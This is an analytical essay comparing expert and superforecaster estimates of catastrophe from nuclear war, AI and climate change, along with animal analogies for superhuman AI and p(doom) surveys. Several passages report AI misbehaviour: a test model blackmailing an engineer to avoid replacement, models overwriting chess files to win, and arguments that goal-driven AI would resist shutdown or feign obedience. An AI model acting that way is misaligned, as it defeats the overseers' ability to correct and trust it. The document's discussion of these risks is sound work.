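The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. The communications network and the failsafe reviews were the clear favourites. Experts expected the network to reduce the risk by 25% and the reviews by 20%, while superforecasters expected 15% and 10%. The groups disagreed by a factor of five about the size of the risk but were much closer on how much the policies would reduce it. This fits the National Academies' preference for relative risks over absolute ones.

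Neither group expected governments to act. Experts gave the network a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 25% if someone spent $500 million on promoting it. Multiplying the medians gives a rough value for that money:

0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125%

That reduction in the chance of at least 10 million deaths would save 12,500 lives in expectation, at $40,000 each. With the superforecasters' medians, the figure is 1,200 lives, at more than $400,000 each. The cost per life saved depends heavily on the absolute risk, which is the estimate the two groups disagree on most.

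### Older surveys and what happened next

The period from spring 2024 to 2045 is about 20 years and 8 months. A 5% risk over that period is about 0.25% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05%. Earlier surveys asked about different events, so the yearly rates in this table are not estimates of the same thing.

| Survey | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997, 11 experts | Nuclear weapon used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
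| Lugar, 2005, 79 experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015, 50 experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 5% over 25 years | 0.2% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2024 survey, experts | 10 million dead before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

The American senator Richard Lugar ran the 2005 survey of experts on national security and the spread of nuclear weapons. The experts gave an 80% chance that the next ten years would pass without a nuclear attack, and none occurred. At the same yearly rate, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an attack would have been about 63%, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove them wrong. But the survey is a reason to treat alarm among experts with some care. Its yearly rate is the highest in the table and slightly above the 2% that Gross proposed two decades later.

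PS21, the Project for Study of the 21st Century, polled national security experts about a far deadlier event, a war that would kill more than about 80 million people. Williams and colleagues report the results inconsistently. Their text gives a median of 5% over 25 years, but a table gives 6.8% by 2030, which they convert to 0.45% a year. Both figures imply an annual rate well below Lugar's, as expected given the higher death toll.

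The 2024 experts' estimate also fits the historical record reasonably well. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a nuclear attack of any size at about 1.2% a year, so the experts' 0.25% would be right if roughly one attack in five led to 10 million deaths.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament against the facts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

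Superforecasters and experts also badly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Both groups made the opposite error on clean technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

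Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which has made them more accurate on AI so far but less accurate on climate technology. The overall tie is therefore poor evidence that the two groups are equally reliable about AI, and the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk deserve less weight than their general record would justify. But someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts.

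In the check, individual forecasters on average didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The whole group's median forecasts did much better than individuals' and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend. Simple rules do well when most questions concern slow changes or rare events that didn't happen, but they don't help predict a catastrophe that would break every trend.

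The organisers had also hoped that good short-term forecasters would share a view of the long-term risks, but the most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ reliably in how much risk they saw.

Participants with the highest reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the 16 top-scoring superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The median among the top-scoring AI experts was 0.24%, but there were only five of them. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, but were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may be social.

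### Small panels, volunteers and tiny probabilities

With 13 people, the median is the seventh-highest answer. If those 13 were a random sample of nuclear specialists, a 95% confidence interval for the median of the whole profession would run from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The 110 experts in the 2024 survey allow a much narrower interval, but most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

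Neither sample was random. People had to volunteer for months of debate about existential risks, which probably attracted those who already took them seriously. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its money and attention to such risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Recruitment for the 2024 survey was broader. Williams and colleagues wrote directly to 514 specialists and asked people to nominate colleagues who disagreed with them, but only 110 experts finished the first round.

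Even ideally chosen respondents might not know how to express a very small chance. Karger said that most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how best to ask about much rarer events. In a public survey, the organisers asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. The answers in odds were about a million times lower. The examples that respondents saw may have contributed to the difference. People used to working with probabilities should be less easily swayed, but the organisers had not tested that on their experts or superforecasters.

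The superforecasters' figures contain a similar puzzle. In 2022, their median chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050 was 1.83%. In 2024, a second group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear war would kill 10 million people before 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second number should be larger, even allowing for the shorter period. The groups were different, and the gap is less than a factor of two. Still, if practised forecasters can give a war a lower probability than one eighty times deadlier, a difference as small as that between 4% for nuclear war and 2.1% for AI can't settle which danger is greater.

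## Analogies for the gap between human and superhuman intelligence

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about what artificial general intelligence would do once it existed. Nobody has observed a system that outthinks people at nearly everything, so writers on both sides use analogies to familiar relationships, such as those between people and ants, gorillas or chickens. Most of the best-known comparisons come from physicists and computer scientists, who made them for different purposes, and two of the comparisons originally had nothing to do with danger.

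### What each comparison was meant to show

Stephen Hawking used ants to explain the risk from AI when he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015. A teacher had written that students kept bringing up evil robots, and Hawking agreed that malice was the wrong thing to worry about. He said that someone building a hydroelectric dam doesn't need to hate ants to flood an anthill (reproduced in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, 2015). By analogy, a very capable system could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. Whether anyone would build such a system is a separate question. Hawking repeated the passage in his last book, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows.

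A year earlier, Hawking had written an article about unreadiness with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether people would just promise to leave the lights on if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. The best-known version is The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), but the blogger Eugene Wei had already quoted the passage that April in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The analogy is a good argument for starting safety research early if superhuman AI is coming, which sceptics dispute. Aliens would also arrive with their goals already formed, whereas developers have some influence over an AI system's goals.

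In *Cosmic Perspective*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (2007) compared humans with chimpanzees to make readers humbler about the human mind, and he was not writing about AI. Chimpanzees are genetically very close to humans, yet no one can teach them long division. Tyson imagined beings whose toddlers would learn multivariable calculus and who would be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. In a talk summarised on the blog Wanderings, he put the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at 1% and asked his audience to picture a life form 1% "more advanced" than humans.

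The 1% difference between human and chimpanzee DNA in Tyson's comparison doesn't measure a difference in intelligence. It amounts to about 30 million letters of DNA, and some of those changes gave humans a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The comparison shows that a difference can look small on one measure and have huge effects on another, but it gives no reason to expect another step of the same size beyond human intelligence.

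Martin Rees wrote in the New Statesman (2010) that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. Gizmodo quoted the same comparison from an essay that accompanied his BBC Reith Lectures that year. In a Dublin lecture he used monkeys and quantum physics instead, according to McGreevy in *Universe may make monkeys of us all*. He later applied the idea to machines in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), suggesting that their insights might be as far beyond people as string theory is beyond a mouse. He described these machines as humanity's successors in understanding the universe and did not use the mouse comparison to argue that they would kill anyone.

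The gorilla analogy is about control. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Russell named this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In June 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

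### What became of the animals

Taken literally, these comparisons lead to very different endings.

| Weaker party | Point of the comparison | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | Harm needs no malice | The colony drowns; perhaps 20 quadrillion ants remain |
| Gorillas | A species can lose control of its future | Around 300,000 remain, all critically endangered |
| Chickens | Life under a cleverer species can be grim | More than 25 billion are alive, nearly all raised for food |
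| Chimpanzees | A small difference can have large effects | A few hundred thousand remain, endangered |

None of these animals is extinct. A permanent loss of control like the gorillas' would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if it cost humanity most of its potential. Ending up in the chickens' position would arguably be one too, even though chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth.

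People who draw this analogy also choose animals that still exist, which makes human treatment of animals look milder than it has been. Hunters wiped out the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, within about two centuries of reaching the islands. So even someone who accepts that superhuman AI would treat people as people have treated animals needs to specify which animals they have in mind.

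### The gorilla argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. People may build AI that exceeds them in intelligence by a similar margin.
3. That advantage would let AI control what happens to humans.
4. AI would use its control in ways that are bad for humans.

Together, these premises imply that building such AI could end in disaster. Russell's gorilla problem covers only the first three, and he presents it as a problem to solve, not a prediction. Hawking's ant analogy is meant to support the fourth.

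Intelligence alone did not give humans control over gorillas. Rees pointed out in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay reprinted by Confluence, that the human brain has barely changed since people lived on the savannah. For nearly all of that time, humans were little threat to gorillas as a species. The threat came with guns, logging, farmland and billions of people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that power, the ability to change the world, is what matters for safety, and that people can limit how much power they give an AI system, however intelligent it is.

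This corrects the analogy and suggests where to put the safeguards, but it is less comforting about how fast AI could accumulate knowledge. Humans needed some 200,000 years to accumulate theirs, partly because one person can teach another only through slow means like sentences. Hinton told Bartlett that he became worried when he realised that digital systems have an enormous advantage in sharing knowledge. Copies of the same model can pool what each has learned by combining the changes to their internal connections. A new system also starts with much of what people have written down.

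Another Reddit user asked Hawking whether a creation could be cleverer than its creator, and he answered that Einstein was smarter than his parents. In an article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, Hawking also wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. Both arguments show that machines could surpass people, but not by how much.

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that any intelligence could surpass humans the way humans surpass apes. According to Rees, Deutsch argues that any process is computable in principle, so nothing has to be beyond human understanding. Rees replied that computing something is different from understanding it. A few lines of code generate the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, but nobody can picture it from the code.

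*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an AI settled a famous problem posed by Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Mathematicians could follow and check the proof, whereas a gorilla could never check a human one, so Deutsch's view has held up well so far. But people who need a month to understand what a system did in an hour are not in control of it, even if they eventually understand its work perfectly.

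### Designed, trained or evolved

Russell himself says that gorillas did not design humans. The Taipei Times (2024) notes that the apes that gave rise to humanity did so by pure chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose. As designers, people can test a system, retrain it, keep it off the internet or decide not to build it, which gorillas never could.

Modern AI developers, however, control less than the word "design" implies. They train a system on vast amounts of data and then find out how it behaves. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan mentions a model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, which occurred in a test with an invented company. The developers published the result.

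Hinton likes to compare present-day AI to a tiger cub, which is cute but will one day be able to kill its owner in seconds. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, traces the remark to a CBS interview in April 2025. Hinton conceded to Bartlett that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because everybody knows a tiger's instincts make it dangerous as an adult, while nobody knows whether AI will be dangerous.

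A biologist raised the best objection to all the animal comparisons in the same Reddit session where Hawking introduced his ant analogy. The biologist argued that species compete for territory and food because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced most, and asked why an AI system, which has no such history, would want to take over anything. Tyson similarly thinks Hawking's fear of hostile aliens reflects what Hawking knew about humans, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Thinks Humans Might Be Too Stupid For Aliens*.

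The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, and that AI never went through that evolution.

Hawking accepted the biologist's premise and wrote that a designed system could in principle have any goal. But he borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any goal leads to the same intermediate goals. A system with the goal of curing a disease, winning a lawsuit or making paper clips will do better if it keeps running and has more money and computers. Even without any fear of death, it might resist being switched off because it can't finish the job while it is off.

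This reply is strong for a system that pursues one goal over months with few limits on its methods, but weak for one that answers a question and stops. The answer to the biologist therefore depends on what companies build, and they have been moving from question-answering systems towards agents that carry out long tasks. Even an agent's goal could include stopping when told to, if developers can train that reliably.

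In a second reply, in May 2026, Hinton argued that competition between companies acts like natural selection because each races to build the most capable system, and he thinks the race will produce beings that aren't nice to people. But competition selects for what customers will pay for, and few customers want a product that disobeys them. Dog breeders also selected strongly for useful behaviour, and they produced animals tamer than wolves. The danger would be a system that seems obedient to buyers but behaves differently when it has more freedom.

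Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of language models, replied to Hinton that the models' makers aren't creating beings, only "interactive fiction" that predicts what beings would say. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right, but that doesn't follow. A chess program beats its opponent without experiencing anything, and a system could run a bank or a weapon badly without an inner life.

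Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticised the idea behind Hawking's ant analogy in a 2019 response to Russell's book. She doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to see that people didn't want what it was doing. Language models understand ordinary requests far better than older programs did, which counts in her favour. But a machine could know what people want and still not act on it, just as the engineer in Hawking's example can probably guess that the ants don't want to drown but floods the anthill anyway.

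### One scale of intelligence or many

Hawking said that machines might exceed humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. He pictured intelligence as a ladder, with snails near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up, then people, and room above them. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

The history of AI supports Kelly's first point. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People underrate those skills because animals have them too. Two examples, from a conversation with Hinton published in Persuasion, are placing a foot safely near a drop and noticing a predator, which lions and elephants can also do.

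The AI systems of 2026 are still uneven in ability, though less so than those Moravec described. They can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they misread pictures that most people would interpret correctly.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans, at least for briefly displayed numbers. (Later experiments found that people can match them with practice.) By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that conclusion would not help the chimpanzees.

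Russell's reply shows that to dominate another species, a species only has to be better at the abilities that decide the contest, such as planning, cooperation or making weapons. So the ladder is a bad picture of intelligence, but the gorilla argument doesn't depend on it. The argument does require a list of the abilities that matter and a comparison of AI with people on each.

Mitchell has also warned against treating every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. That warning was more persuasive when each program did only one thing. The same language models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, though they remain better at some tasks than others.

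### What a knight is worth

In most of these comparisons nobody can say how large the gap is. Chess is an exception, because players have ratings on the Elo scale. If a player is *D* points behind, the share of the points that he or she can expect to win is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a draw counts as half a point.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
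| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

In chess, about 400 rating points separate a strong club player from a grandmaster. The best programs are roughly 1,000 points above an ordinary grandmaster. The exact gap is uncertain because programs mostly play one another, but in an even game the grandmaster would have practically no chance.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. Komodo's rating was 1,000 points higher than his, so with equal pieces he could have expected to score about a fiftieth of a point in total. He won 5–1, the result expected of a player rated 280 points above his opponent, so in that match the missing knight was worth roughly 1,300 points. Six games give only a rough estimate, but they show that an advantage in resources can outweigh a very large advantage in skill.

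That is encouraging for people, who would start with nearly everything, including the factories, power stations, armies and computers. Even a new AI system that planned better than any general would own nothing, so it would need someone or something to carry out its plans.

The handicap a person needs depends on the program, however. Komodo's designers built it to play with a full set of pieces, but by 2025 a version of another program, Leela, trained to play a knight down, was beating grandmasters in fast games. It had learned to avoid simple exchanges and set problems that people solve badly under time pressure. Grandmasters did better with more time to think, which is a reason to keep fast-moving decisions away from systems that nobody can follow.

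Chess also has rules that the world lacks. A player can't talk an opponent into handing over a queen, but companies willingly give AI agents money, passwords and computers because this makes the agents more useful. A player also can't rewrite the position, but Rogelberg describes a March 2025 study in which AI models that were supposed to win at chess did something close to that by overwriting the game's files. A lead in resources protects people only if the other side can't acquire or change those resources.

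Intelligence helps less in other games. Anyone who knows the right strategy for noughts and crosses can at least draw against any opponent, and thinking harder doesn't help in a fair lottery. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that chance or missing information similarly limits what anyone can achieve in many real tasks. Medicine, war and politics probably lie somewhere between chess and a lottery, and where they lie may matter more than how far an AI system's intelligence exceeds that of humans.

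### Does a baby control its mother?

In December 2024, Hinton told BBC listeners that there were very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years* (2024) reported. His example, according to Madhyamam, was a baby and its mother. By August 2025 he was calling this relationship "the only model we have". He proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would still care for people after it became more intelligent than them.

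The exception may be less unusual than Hinton thinks. Presidents command generals who know far more about war, and shareholders can dismiss managers who know far more about the company. Hinton gave Bartlett the example of a dim chief executive whose brilliant assistant makes everything work, though she may one day wonder why she needs the boss. Law, money and custom restrain the better-informed party in all these cases, but the gaps in ability are tiny compared with those Hinton has in mind.

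A baby can get food and comfort from its mother by crying, but she decides where they live and when they go to the doctor. The comparison shows that a stronger party can look after a weaker one, not that the weaker one can be in charge. A baby also grows up and takes over its own life, but under Hinton's plan humanity never would, so people might live well and still have permanently lost control.

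Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, objected at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI. A writer for TechCentral.ie called the metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. The same article quotes Hinton as preferring mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but people worried about control would want an assistant mainly because they can fire it.

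The analogy of a mother and her baby also lacks a mechanism, so for now it only describes a goal for research. Hinton told Bartlett that evolution put a lot of work into making mothers unable to bear the sound of their baby crying, and he agreed that this fails with some mothers. A mother also shares half her genes with her child, which is why evolution favoured the instinct. AI has no maternal hormones and shares no genes with us, and Hinton said in Las Vegas that it wasn't clear to him how to build a substitute. That December, he told Zhao (2025) that he had held the view for only a few months.

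### Persuasion and probability

Comparisons can change people's minds without adding evidence. In a 2011 experiment, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people the same crime statistics for an imaginary city but described crime to some as a beast and to others as a virus. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read about a virus. Almost all the participants said the statistics had influenced their answer. Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to find the effect in similar experiments three years later, so it is probably small or fragile. People may also react differently to comparisons involving gorillas and AI than to ones about crime. Still, the 2011 result is a reason to be suspicious when a vivid comparison feels convincing.

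Analogies can rebut the claim that the risk is zero because no creation could overpower its creators. Parents can raise children who outdo them, and humans took over the gorillas' world despite being physically weaker. Beyond that, such comparisons are of little use. Gorillas would be endangered whether AI turned out to be dangerous or harmless, so a Bayesian can't use their plight to judge which is more likely.

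The probability has to come from the other premises, and two people can agree completely about gorillas while disagreeing about those. Suppose one of them gives a 90% chance that people will build AI with that kind of advantage, an 80% chance that it could then take control, and a 50% chance that it would do so with disastrous results. The other says 50%, 20% and 2%:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.2%

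Their estimates differ by a factor of 180, and no further facts about apes would bring them closer.

Hinton told Bartlett that nobody knows how to estimate the probability of AI wiping out humanity, and that his own figure of 10% to 20% was "just gut". He based it on the fact that people are still the ones building these systems and are fairly ingenious, not on the analogies to chickens and tiger cubs.

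## Estimates for advanced AI compared with nuclear war and environmental collapse

Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is one of dozens of personal estimates of the chance that AI will end in disaster. People call such an estimate a *p(doom)* and often give it without a date or a definition of doom. The estimates range from Yann LeCun's, below 0.01%, to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's, above 95%, which is nearly 10,000 times higher. Researchers who study nuclear war or climate change don't disagree on that scale about the central risks. Estimates of AI risk vary more partly because the people making them are often answering different questions.

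### Ord's estimates for all three

Toby Ord's figures are the easiest to compare because he applied the same definition to every risk. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times the risk from nuclear war.

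Ord has explained his AI figure of 1 in 10 as the product of two guesses. He thinks there is about an even chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. His nuclear figure of 1 in 1,000 can be split the same way. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is 63%, and about one war in 630 would be an existential catastrophe. On those numbers, the two triggering events are about equally likely, and the hundredfold gap comes almost entirely from the chance that each would lead to existential catastrophe. Researchers have simulated the aftermath of nuclear war, including its effects on the wheat harvest, but nothing similar supports the one-in-five figure for AI.

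### Panels, surveys and p(doom)

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In May and June 2026 the organisers asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe directly, using the usual threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

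| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular pace of progress, so an overall estimate has to weight the two rows by how likely each pace is. For example, if rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, the overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4% by 2100.

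The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the median was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was about 30%. Subtracting AI's share leaves roughly 5% for everything else in both worlds, though medians don't subtract exactly. So these experts seem to think that nuclear war, disease and other non-AI causes are about as dangerous however fast AI improves, and that rapid AI progress adds a risk about twice as large as all of those combined.

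In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half put the chance at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had invited roughly 20,000 people to take part. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined, arguing that their wording promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

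The median rose to 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI. The two medians can't both be right, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, but the samples were large, so naming a mechanism probably made the outcome feel more likely.

People who work on the problem give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median for human extinction from all causes by 2100 was about 1% in the early 2020s, although nobody could score those forecasts if extinction happened.

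*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) collects several individuals' estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of "annihilation".

Each row of the table below uses one definition and one time span. The tournament rows give medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

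| Source and date | Bad outcome | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% climate, 0.1% other damage |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 10% of humanity dead in five years | By 2100 | 12% | 8% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | – |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – |
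| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | – |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction that needed climate change | By 2100 | – | – | 1% combined, with a far lower median |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | 5% | – | – |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% | – | – |
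| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% of humanity dead in five years | By 2100 | 2% slow, 10% rapid | – | – |
| Metaculus, early 2020s | Extinction | By 2100 | About 1%, all causes together | – | – |
| Musk | "Annihilation" | None stated | 20% | – | – |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% | – | – |
| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans dead | 10 years | Over 10% | – | – |

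### Which rows can be compared

It is safest to compare risks within a single row, and only Ord's row covers all three. The tournament rows allow the same comparison for AI and nuclear war, although separate panels of experts answered the two questions. Ord and both tournament groups think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction or something equally final. Ord puts it at 100 times as likely, and the tournament groups put it at about five times.

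Some rows also match because the LEAP experts and the tournament experts considered the same outcome by the same date. In 2022, AI specialists gave 12% with no assumption about the speed of progress, while the LEAP experts gave a lower figure, 10%, for a world of rapid progress. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, so the difference probably reflects who took part.

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey and the safety leaders answered nearly the same question, and the leaders' median is five times as high. The leaders' 25% is not directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3%, because the 3% covers only extinction. One of the leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

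Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. This isn't a ten-year figure, because Greenblatt's estimate also covers the three centuries after the takeover.

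Hubinger's estimate has a clear outcome and date, and it conflicts sharply with the tournament's forecasts. A risk of more than 10% in ten years is a little over 1% a year, which is about the central estimate for the yearly risk of nuclear war. But Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone, whereas a nuclear war would very probably leave survivors. Musk's and Amodei's numbers can't be compared with any other estimate, because "really, really badly" might mean extinction, dictatorship or a depression.

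Anthropic said in its stock market filing that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Companies list every danger they can think of in such legal disclosures, partly because investors can sue over omissions. The warning is evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but it is not an estimate of how likely it is.

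### How the Lancet Commission chose 17 threats

In October 2026 a commission of 35 people convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* tried to compare AI, nuclear war and climate change, along with obesity and poor schooling. It measured them in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The commission included a threat if it forecast that the threat would cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100 and if policy could still change the outcome. For comparison, Covid-19 caused about 500 million.

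Natalia Kanem, who chaired the commission with the health statistician Christopher Murray, called the definition "deliberately inclusive". It included 17 threats but excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory cause human extinction. By a rough calculation, a disaster that killed 9 billion people, each with 40 healthy years ahead of them, would cause the loss of 360 billion DALYs, so it would need a probability of about 1 in 360 to reach an expected loss of one billion. The chance this century of an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre wide is about 1 in 120,000, which would be far too low even if every such impact killed everyone.

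By the same arithmetic, the tournament superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI would mean an expected loss of 1.4 billion DALYs, barely enough to qualify, while the AI experts' 3% would mean nearly 11 billion. The commission's own figure for malicious AI is 10.4 billion, about the same as for natural pandemics. The commission may have used a different method and included smaller disasters, but switching from one group of forecasters to another could move AI from the middle of the list to the bottom. The estimates for obesity rest on data from every country, whereas the commission acknowledged that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened yet.

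### Why climate change did not get the extinction label

The commission gave only nuclear conflict and malicious AI "extinction potential" this century. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes its reasons for including nuclear war, which are the famine that would follow and superforecasters' recognition of it as one of the few threats able to end humanity. Like the tournament, the commission counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. It did not expect climate change to threaten extinction before the 22nd century, which is outside the study period, but it forecast that high emissions would cause 1.89 billion more DALYs than low emissions.

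The judgement on climate fits the physical evidence, but the forecasts behind it couldn't have shown otherwise. The commission's report doesn't name its forecasters, but Anderson found that its figures for AI came from the 2022 tournament, whose published extinction forecasts don't include climate change. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave climate change a combined figure of 1%. That is hard to believe, but if the commission had used it instead, climate change would have ranked above both nuclear war and AI among superforecasters.

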